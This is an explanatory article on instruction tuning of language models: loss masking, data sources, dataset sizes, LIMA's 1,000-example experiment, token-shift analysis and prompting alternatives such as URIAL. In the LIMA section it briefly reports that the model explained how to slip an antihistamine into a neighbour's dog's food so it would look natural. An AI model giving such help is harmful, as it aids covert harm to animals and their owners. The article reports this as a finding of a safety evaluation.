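# Instruction tuning on curated question-answer pairs: what it adds to pre-training and where it falls short

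## What is instruction tuning, and how is it done?

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than merely continue text. Developers show the model many requests, each paired with a good response, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar responses more likely. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training that makes target responses to given prompts more likely. SFT can train a model for one narrow task, such as sorting support emails, but instruction tuning covers many kinds of request in the hope that the model learns to answer requests in general.

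Instruction tuning became popular in the early 2020s. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to two developments. Researchers had begun to recast many language tasks in a common text-to-text format, and they had found that large models could handle new tasks when the prompt contained a few examples. Training models explicitly on instructions and responses made them much more reliable at handling new tasks.

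### From continuing text to answering

Pre-training comes first. The model reads a vast body of text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, and it assigns a probability to any text by multiplying its predictions together:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. To generate text, software picks a likely next token, appends it, and repeats.

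Given the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a model that has only been pre-trained produces text that tends to follow those words in the kind of text it was trained on. That might be a recipe. But the words could also open a forum post that continues "that doesn't use raw eggs, my sister is pregnant", or appear in a list of cooking requests, followed by "Give me a recipe for panna cotta". Pre-training doesn't specifically teach the model to favor the continuation the user wanted.

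Lambert reproduces two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, built on the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office in two sentences and stopped. Tülu 3 had gone through all of post-training (everything after pre-training), so the difference can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone. But the base model could already produce the fact before any post-training. A user can also get answers from a base model by adding "please give me the answer" or a few worked examples to the prompt, though Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, calls this inconvenient and of limited effect.

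Each training example pairs an instruction with a response, here the tiramisu request and a good recipe. A program first uses a chat template to turn the pair into one sequence of tokens. The sequence consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the recipe, and another end-of-turn marker. Many templates also allow a system message at the start, where a developer can put standing instructions or today's date. The markers mean little to a base model. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a recent open model, describes SFT as the stage that introduces the template and teaches the roles and control tokens.

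The template lets the model answer a prompt by continuing text. Software feeds the model everything up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the next token, but it has now trained on sequences in which a response follows that marker. The software stops generation when the model produces the end-of-turn marker. Lambert suggests an exercise in which a small base model trains on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written pairs. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

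### The loss, and which tokens count

Training needs a number to push down. For a response of T tokens r₁ to r_T, that number is

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(r₁ | instruction) + log p(r₂ | instruction, r₁) + … + log p(r_T | instruction, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)]

The terms in the bracket sum to log p(response | instruction), which is how *Select and Improve* (2026) writes the SFT objective. This is the same loss as in pre-training, except that it counts only the response tokens.

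In this example, the instruction is "Which cheese goes into tiramisu?" and the response is "It is mascarpone", which we assume is four tokens long, including the end-of-turn marker as the last token. The probabilities below are invented, and a single real update would usually change them less than shown here. Logarithms are natural.

| Response token | p before | −log p before | p after | −log p after |
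|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| mascarpone | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| end-of-turn marker | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| **Mean (the loss)** | | **1.73** | | **1.40** |

The probability of the whole response, the product of the four, rises from 0.001 to about 0.0037. Most of the improvement comes from the opening word and the end marker, because "is" and "mascarpone" were already more likely given the words before them. Training pushes up the score of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so the least likely tokens get the strongest push. The model predicts "mascarpone" after the example's words "It is", even if it would have started the response differently on its own, so during this stage it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

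*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports an SFT run whose loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 updates. This means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to each target token rose from about 0.28 to about 0.74. The model already followed instructions before the run began. A loss this low is evidence that the model closely imitates the training answers, but it doesn't measure whether those answers are good.

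The formula contains no term for the tokens of the instruction. The model conditions on them, but training does not penalise it for failing to predict them. Practitioners call this masking the prompt. One obvious reason for it is that an assistant has to write responses, not users' questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), a report on an early Arabic-English model, describes masking the prompt, as the earlier Alpaca model did, so that short responses would not suffer. With a 200-token instruction and a five-token answer, almost all the terms in an unmasked average would come from the instruction.

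When a conversation has several turns, developers can train the model on every assistant turn or only on the last. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches. The version of Mellum2 that answers directly trained on every assistant turn. The version that reasons before answering trained only on the last turn, with each long conversation split into up to five examples.

Masking the prompt is probably not always the best setting. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate loss weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models, covering five base models and three datasets. The standard setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) never had the best average score in any of the 15 model-dataset combinations. The best weights beat it by a relative 6.55% on average.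 That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, picked on the same benchmarks. In several combinations, the gain was below 2%. More surprisingly, training on the prompts alone, with no loss on the responses, often improved instruction following over the base model.

Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that including the instructions in the loss helps most when long instructions are paired with brief answers or when there are few examples, apparently because it reduces overfitting. Masking the instructions looks like a sound default, though one that somewhat hurts performance in those two cases.

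The remaining settings are conservative. Lambert reports that OLMo 2, an open model, used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. SFT also used much smaller batches of text per update.

### Where the pairs come from

Academic datasets were an early source of question-answer pairs. Researchers had spent years building labelled datasets for single tasks, and a template can turn each item into a request and a response. For example, a film review labelled "positive" becomes the request "Is the following review positive or negative?", followed by the review, and the response is "positive". FLAN, an early instruction-tuning project at Google, used up to 30,000 examples from each of 62 such datasets. Hanada estimates the total at roughly a million pairs. This method takes little effort, but the requests come from tasks that suited researchers,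 and few users ask an assistant to label film reviews.

Paying people to write responses produces data closer to real use. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, started from about 10,000 examples, most of them human-written. Cost limits the size of such datasets, and the choice of writers affects what they contain. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists two limitations of InstructGPT's data: the labellers were not representative, and almost all of it was in English.

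The cheapest source of question-answer pairs is another model. Self-Instruct, a procedure from late 2022, prompted a model with some hand-written tasks to generate new tasks and answers, then filtered out near-duplicates. Stanford's Alpaca project adapted the procedure in 2023. The cleaned version of its dataset that Chatterjee and colleagues used holds 52,000 pairs, all generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Both datasets are now outdated, but the approach has prevailed. Lambert judges that large synthetic datasets work best for most tasks.

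Current instruction-tuning sets combine many kinds of data. The set used to train Olmo 3, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 2.1 million examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the set and reprints its breakdown. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, supplies 302,406 examples, and another 227,579 cover tool use. OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote by hand, supplies 7,132 (about 0.3%), and 69 more are "hardcoded".

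### Its place in the pipeline

OpenAI set the classic order with InstructGPT. It started with instruction tuning, then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the assistant towards responses the reward model scores highly. Many developers have since replaced or supplemented the last two stages with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a reward model, and have added RL on tasks where a program can check the result.

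SFT comes before RL because RL works from scores for the model's own attempts, and those scores provide no information if every attempt fails in the same way. Verma describes a search agent whose queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check. RL could begin to work only after a short SFT pass on a few hundred well-formed examples enabled some attempts to pass.

Instruction tuning (SFT) still comes directly after the base model in two recent reports. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe SFT, then DPO, then RL. Meta's October 2026 report on an open model for consumer hardware, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes SFT followed by RL and on-policy distillation, in which a larger model grades the smaller one's own output token by token.

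There are exceptions. *Limite 1B* (2026) starts with distillation and DPO and adds short SFT stages later, and Ettinger and colleagues released an experimental variant of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to RL.

The line between pre-training and instruction tuning has blurred. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of base-model training. A "base model" of 2025 or 2026 may therefore have seen many questions with answers before instruction tuning starts, which makes any before-and-after comparison harder to interpret.

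### Judging the result

One way to evaluate an assistant is to have a person or a model compare its answers with another model's and pick the better answer to each prompt. The share of comparisons the assistant wins is its win rate. AlpacaEval, a common benchmark of this kind, has 805 prompts, so a model that wins on 483 of them has a win rate of 60%. Chatterjee and colleagues used text-davinci-003 as the opponent and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

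A win rate measures something that users care about and no program can compute. Its weakness is that the judge responds to how an answer reads, so the longer and friendlier of two tiramisu recipes may win even if its quantities are wrong. Some evaluations try to correct for length. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), for example, reports a length-controlled win rate to guard against verbosity. A win rate also depends on the opponent, and beating a model from 2022 is no longer a significant achievement.

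The alternative is a benchmark with checkable answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems whose final answers are known numbers. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and its strict score counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets every such instruction in it. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they don't reward an answer for being long. But they miss any fault they don't check for. A ninety-word text about tyres satisfies the word limit in "Give me a recipe for tiramisu in under 100 words", and a GSM8K solution with faulty reasoning passes if the final number is right.

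A model can improve on one kind of measure while stalling or getting worse on the other, so a single score can mislead. In a set of trials on OLMo 2, Ettinger and colleagues added one type of data at a time to a basic SFT mix. WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2 but barely changed GSM8K (30.1 to 32.2) and lowered IFEval by two points. Examples of precise instruction following raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and GSM8K to 42.2 but left AlpacaEval almost unchanged at 5.5. Scores also diverged in later stages of training. Between DPO and the final version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, AlpacaEval fell from 69.7 to 59.8 while MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, rose from 86.6 to 93.4.

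Another problem with checkable benchmarks is that developers train for them. The post-training recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), adapted from Tülu 3, uses GSM8K's own training problems and IFEval-style constraints as RL data. The same Olmo 3.1 model scores 88.8 on IFEval but 39.7 on IFBench, a similar test whose constraints the model's developers had not used during development. GSM8K scores have little room left to improve, since an intermediate 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint already reached 91.1 after SFT. The main scorecard in *Muse Glimmer 30B* omits GSM8K and IFEval and lists IFBench and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition instead.

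## How few examples can turn a base model into an assistant?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced a usable assistant with 1,000 examples, compared with the 2.1 million used for Olmo 3. They trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model of the time, with ordinary SFT on these question-answer pairs, which total about 750,000 tokens. They used no reward model or RL. The resulting model is also called LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

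The experiment tested what the researchers named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already write forum posts, exam papers, sales copy and helpful answers. On this view, instruction tuning only teaches it to respond to users with helpful answers. The researchers reasoned that if the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

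### The 1,000 pairs

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts that varied as much as possible and responses that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They took 750 pairs from online communities, wrote 200 themselves, and picked 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an academic collection of language tasks.

| Source | Pairs | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Mean response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
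| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 |
| Reddit, WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 40 | 334 |

The researchers sampled topics fairly evenly from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. For wikiHow, a site of moderated how-to articles, they used the title as the prompt and the article as the response, changing "This article" to "The following answer". They chose the 150 Reddit stories and poems by hand because popular Reddit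 posts are often jokes. They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because a consistent format had helped in early trials.

Based on the averages in the table, wikiHow supplies a fifth of the pairs but nearly half of the tokens. The pairs the researchers wrote themselves contain about a tenth of the tokens.

Training was short. At 32 examples per update, one pass through the data takes about 31 updates, and the researchers picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes, after very roughly 150 to 300 updates. They picked it by reading the model's answers to 50 development prompts. The loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers would have been a misleading guide, because it got worse as training went on while the model's own answers improved.

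### Against the assistants of 2023

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to a prompt with another model's and said which was better or that neither was. Of the 300 prompts, 230 came from a second group of the researchers and 70 from Reddit's AskReddit forum. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, the OpenAI model that had written Alpaca's training data. The other models' answers all date from April 2023.

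These figures combine LIMA's wins with ties, so they are not win rates. The workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. They also preferred Bard's answer more often than LIMA's, choosing Bard's in 42% of comparisons, since LIMA's 58% includes ties. Each figure has a sampling error of five or six percentage points either way.

The workers' judgments were reasonably consistent. On 50 shared examples, pairs of crowd workers scored 82% for agreement, with half a point given when only one of them called a tie. This score should be compared with a baseline of 52%, which two people would get if they answered at random and called a tie one time in five, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

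Comparisons with GPT-4, Claude and Bard provide little evidence about how much data instruction tuning needs, because those models had different base models from LIMA's and differed in far more than their instruction sets. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative, because the researchers trained their own version of it from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as LIMA, using Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written pairs. The workers tended to prefer LIMA. This suggests that 1,000 carefully prepared pairs can work better than 52,000 careless ones, but not whether they can match 52,000 prepared with equal care.

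Raters can also prefer a fluent answer that gets facts wrong. In one of Zhou and colleagues' sample dialogues, the model writes a fluent account of the Apollo 11 landing but says that Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 that failed to do what the prompt asked. For 43 of those prompts, the training set contained something of a similar format, such as a request for advice or a letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar formats, the researchers added 13 more such prompts to the other seven. Of the 20 answers, nine were excellent and four failed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model generalises well, while conceding that the sample is small. Four failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 6% to 44%.

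### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out why the 1,000 pairs were effective, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that vary one factor at a time. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and sets of 2,000 examples, because the smaller model trained less stably on 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of prompt variety, researchers compared a model trained on filtered Stack Exchange pairs with one trained on wikiHow pairs, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. But wikiHow responses are more than three times as long and come from a different kind of writer, and the researchers acknowledge that such differences may have affected the result.

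The test of quality is cleaner, because both sets came from Stack Exchange and only one was filtered as described above. Filtering raised the mean grade by 0.5 points. Some of that gain may only reflect length, since the filter removed every short answer. Under the grader's instructions, only detailed answers can get a 4 or higher, and only answers organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get a 6.

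The researchers kept doubling the filtered Stack Exchange set, up to 16 times its starting size, and the model's grades stayed flat. They infer that, as long as quality stays high, returns depend on the variety of prompts and not on the number of examples alone. Selecting good examples has since become a research topic of its own. The experiment only added more answers of one kind, from one site, and a model graded the results for helpfulness. It therefore doesn't show how 16 times as many worked mathematics problems would affect a model's mathematics.

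### What a few dozen examples changed

LIMA's 1,000 training pairs each have a single turn, but the model could still hold a limited conversation. In six of ten live conversations, it stopped following instructions within three exchanges. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model from the base model on all 1,030 examples. When they repeated the conversations with the same starting prompts, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. The new model did better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in three.

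This is perhaps the strongest evidence in the paper for the hypothesis. Ten conversations is a small sample, and turns within a conversation are not independent, but a drop from 15 failures to one is too large to dismiss as noise. Thirty dialogues also seem too few to teach a model what it means to refer back to something said earlier, so the base model could probably do this already and the examples made it the expected behaviour.

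A few examples also helped with layout. An early version of LIMA often ignored requests for a specified structure, so the researchers added six examples with such requirements, including a product page with set sections. The model could then write a marketing plan under the five headings a user had asked for, though no training example was a marketing plan. The evidence is a couple of printed before-and-after answers rather than a measured rate.

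In 13 of the pairs the researchers wrote themselves, the answer fully or partly refuses a harmful or offensive request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to provide a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, in a way that would "look natural", LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version without the 13 pairs, so we don't know how much those pairs contributed to the 80%.

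### From a small set to a large claim

Zhou and colleagues write that their results strongly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their argument is good for knowledge, because a thousand examples can't contain the facts needed to answer 300 unrelated questions, so LIMA must have learned nearly all of those facts in pre-training.

The argument about capabilities is weaker. The success of a small set fits the hypothesis, but the result would look the same if instruction tuning could also teach real skills that the test didn't require. Most of the test prompts were typical chatbot or forum requests for advice, explanations or short pieces of writing. The study reports no scores on mathematics, programming or any other task with a checkable answer. A model could stop improving at chat after 1,000 examples and still improve a lot at other tasks with a million.

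The hypothesis is also loosely worded. "Almost entirely" has no number attached, and it isn't obvious whether working through a problem step by step counts as a capability or a format. Later researchers have tried to define the hypothesis more precisely, for example in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), and have tested it on tasks with checkable answers.

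Zhou and colleagues are more cautious about the model itself. They say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. Their main comparison could not have revealed this because it used one answer per prompt and so measured typical quality. Someone who releases an assistant to the public also has to worry about the worst answer in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues also note that writing such examples takes much mental effort and is hard to scale up.

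### How large current sets are

Most developers of open models have chosen larger sets. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 939,000 examples for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and the institute more than doubled that number for its next release. Some developers still use small sets. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish models, describes one that mixes hand-written, converted and synthetic examples, though it still has about 37 times as many tokens as LIMA's.

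Much of the growth has little to do with chat. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), about three quarters of the SFT tokens are records of a model using tools to carry out programming tasks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe that draws on 17 public datasets, gives general chat only 12% of the tokens that count in the loss, while mathematics and coding agents take up 49%. Its examples average about 4,900 tokens, against LIMA's 750, because many contain long reasoning traces or many steps of tool use. A quarter of the tokens in *Jais 3* (2026) repeat data from an earlier training stage to protect abilities the model already had.

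*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a recipe that is almost the opposite of LIMA's careful selection. For most of the SFT stage, the developers trained on everything their pipelines had generated, whether or not the solutions were correct. At the end, they trained again on only the correct ones. The smallest recent set with reasoning traces in the table below belongs to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model.

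| Model | Examples | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 750,000 | Zhou and colleagues |
| PLLuM | 57,940 | 28 million | *PLLuM* |
| OLMo 2 | 939,000 | – | *Extracting alignment data in open models* |
| SmolLM3 | – | 1.8 billion, seen four times | Hugging Face |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | – | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Laguna M.1 and XS.2 | – | 40 billion, up to three times | *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* |
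| Rufus-Air | 9.01 million | 44.5 billion | Chang and colleagues |
| Jais 3 | 22.2 million | 40.8 billion | *Jais 3* |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | – | 330 billion, repeats included | *K2-Horizon* |

The last figure is 440,000 times LIMA's, but these numbers depend on where a developer draws the line between training stages. Before SmolLM3's SFT stage, Hugging Face trained it on 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, already in a chat template, and called this mid-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts the model's post-training data at 37.5 billion tokens, about 20 times the SFT set, and the mid-training stage probably accounts for most of the difference. The developers of K2-Horizon and Olmo 3 included SFT-style data when training their base models, so repeating LIMA's experiment on such a model would provide weaker evidence than it did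 in 2023.

Extra examples can produce gains that a preference study like LIMA's would not show. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model twice, once from the base model and once from a model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning examples (2.27 million in the final 7B recipe). The additional stage raised MATH from 60.3 to 65.9, GSM8K from 87.6 to 91.1 and IFEval from 81.0 to 84.7. AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to LIMA's preference study, barely changed, going from 27.0 to 27.1.

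More data eventually stops helping, but the point at which this happens varies. Chang and colleagues trained for three passes over their 9 million examples, and scores on held-out benchmarks levelled off within the first pass while the training loss kept falling. When Ettinger and colleagues gave their reasoning model further SFT on another model's traces, it got worse. By contrast, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small open model, reports that coding, reasoning and instruction-following scores kept improving as SFT went on.

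Chang and colleagues call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", but they also write that it "elicits" much of the model's capability, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. After SFT and before any RL, their model correctly answered 91% of the problems in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. That score and the size of the training set don't show how much of the skill was already in the base model.

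## What does instruction tuning change in what a model writes?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time to find out how much of a tuned model's answers the base model would have written anyway. A finished assistant's scores don't show this. The aim was to test the superficial alignment hypothesis more directly than LIMA had.

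### Measuring the shift

The researchers first had the tuned model answer a question using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question plus the answer up to that point and noted how it ranked the token the tuned model had written. They call a position "unshifted" if the base model also ranks that token first, "marginal" if it ranks it second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks it lower. The change in the probabilities themselves is called token distribution shift.

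Suppose the tuned model answers the tiramisu request with "Of course! You will need mascarpone". Given only the request, the base model may rank "Of" fiftieth as the next token, because few web pages continue that way. Given the request and "Of course! You will need", it may well rank "mascarpone" first. "Of" would then count as shifted and "mascarpone" as unshifted.

Lin and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Because Llama-2-7B-chat was trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT, they also tested two models tuned with SFT alone, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They reported that 5–7% of positions shifted for the three pairs, although the 92.2% figure implies slightly more for the Llama-2 pair.

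The shifted tokens are mostly related to style or caution. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), some introduce a list ("Here", "1"), and others begin a warning or refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). One frequent token, "Rem", is the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Facts are mostly at unshifted positions. In a sample answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size are unshifted.

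The shifts also shrink as the answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the tokens the tuned model chooses rank above fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and late in an answer the base model often assigns them a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, their term for SFT and reinforcement learning together, mainly teaches the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model.

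### Why a few tokens can matter so much

In this test, the base model only predicts the next token of an answer that the tuned model has already begun, so every prediction benefits from the tuned model's earlier choices. If the base model wrote the answer on its own and had an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing with the tuned model at each position, it would match all of the first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the disagreements cluster at the start. After the first mismatch, the base model would be writing a different text, which might be a second question or a forum post.

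Lin and colleagues point out that the base model can answer a question fluently if someone supplies the opening "Thank you for asking! The". This is good evidence that the model had the knowledge before instruction tuning. It also suggests that whether a user gets an answer at all can depend on a few words.

A low percentage doesn't mean that the change is simple, either. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare it to chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program may make the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

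Two later studies tested the effect of such tokens by intervening on them. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, first found that base models tend to be uncertain where the shifts occur. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at about 11% of positions, which included more than 80% of the shifted positions. They therefore let a large base model write until its top probability fell below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4), had a small tuned model supply the next word, and then returned control to the large model. The small model, which also determined when the answer ended, affected only about 10% of the tokens.

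On 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8 alone and 57.9 with words from Llama-2-7B-chat, slightly above the 56.7 of its own chat version. Adding words from a small tuned Gemma raised Gemma-2-27B's average from 12.4 to 70.3, compared with 74.4 for its tuned version. The small model can't have supplied all of the missing skill, because on a task of joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and the small tuned Gemma 4.7%, but the two together scored 86%.

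An example from Fei and colleagues shows how stylistic words can affect the substance of an answer. The model has to work out how many of 43 pupils didn't get a callback if 26 did. Llama-2-70B alone immediately answers 21, which is wrong. With nudging, the answer begins "Sure, I'd" and a later nudge adds "So, let's", after which the base model works through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17. "So" and "let's" start a step-by-step solution here, though they would look like filler on a list of shifted tokens.

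The other intervention concerns RL rather than instruction tuning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had the base model Qwen2.5-32B answer AIME 2024 mathematics problems, and swapped in tokens from an RL-trained version where the two models' probabilities differed most. Changing an average of 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, about the level of the RL model. Inserting 29 base-model tokens per answer into the RL model's output lowered its accuracy to about 8%. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, although the inserted base-model tokens were mostly plausible and often looked interchangeable with the originals.

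These experiments support Lin and colleagues' finding that the two models differ at few positions. They also show that the share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much training improved the model.

### A prompt in place of training

If tuning mostly supplies a style, a prompt might supply it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It uses in-context learning, which steers a model through its prompt without changing its weights. The prompt contains general instructions for an assistant and three fixed question-answer pairs, 1,011 tokens in all. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered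 list where appropriate and a short summary. The answer about the friend comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

OpenAI models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its chat version scored 4.47. On the stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official tuned versions, with 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70B.

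The jump from 3.18 to 4.33 shows how much the style of the examples matters, at least to the judge. But the test favours URIAL, because Lin and colleagues modelled the example answers on ChatGPT's style and then had OpenAI models grade the results, partly on how engaging they were. They acknowledge that programming, mathematics and agents may still need tuning.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, GPT-4 grades a model's answer and then its reply to a follow-up request, each out of 10.

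| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL did better than the tuned version in the first turn only on the first two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did clearly worse on the other three, and the gap was much larger in the second turn. Most of the tuned versions had also gone through preference training or RL, so the table doesn't isolate what instruction tuning adds.

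Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same question-answer pairs both as examples in a prompt and as data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods gave nearly equal first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which only SFT kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples.

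The methods differed more on the second turn. None of these examples had a follow-up question. Training on more of them still improved second-turn answers, but putting more of them in the prompt made those answers worse than the base model's. Adding three two-turn examples to URIAL fixed part of the problem, raising Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.43, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

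A further experiment helps to explain why URIAL looked so strong. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, and their code also penalized repeated tokens. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues made the sampling more random, the base model's answers got worse, but the tuned model's hardly changed. Tuning had evidently lowered the probability of bad continuations that greedy decoding never picks. Lin and colleagues compared only token ranks, which don't reflect this change. A token whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.95 counts as "unshifted" if it was already ranked first, but a user who samples from the model will notice the difference.

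### Answers without questions

The researchers also varied the examples in URIAL's prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with the three full question-answer pairs, 6.83 with the answers alone, and 6.25 with no examples. It scored only 4.48 with the questions alone, and 3.73 when the questions were paired with answers to unrelated kinds of question. Good example answers seem to matter far more than showing which question each one belongs to, although mismatched pairs do harm.

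Hewitt and colleagues found the same in training. Instruction tuning raises the probability of a response given an instruction. They replaced every instruction with an empty string, so that training raised the probability of the response given only the chat template. They call this method response tuning, and they applied it to Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B using LIMA's question-answer pairs.

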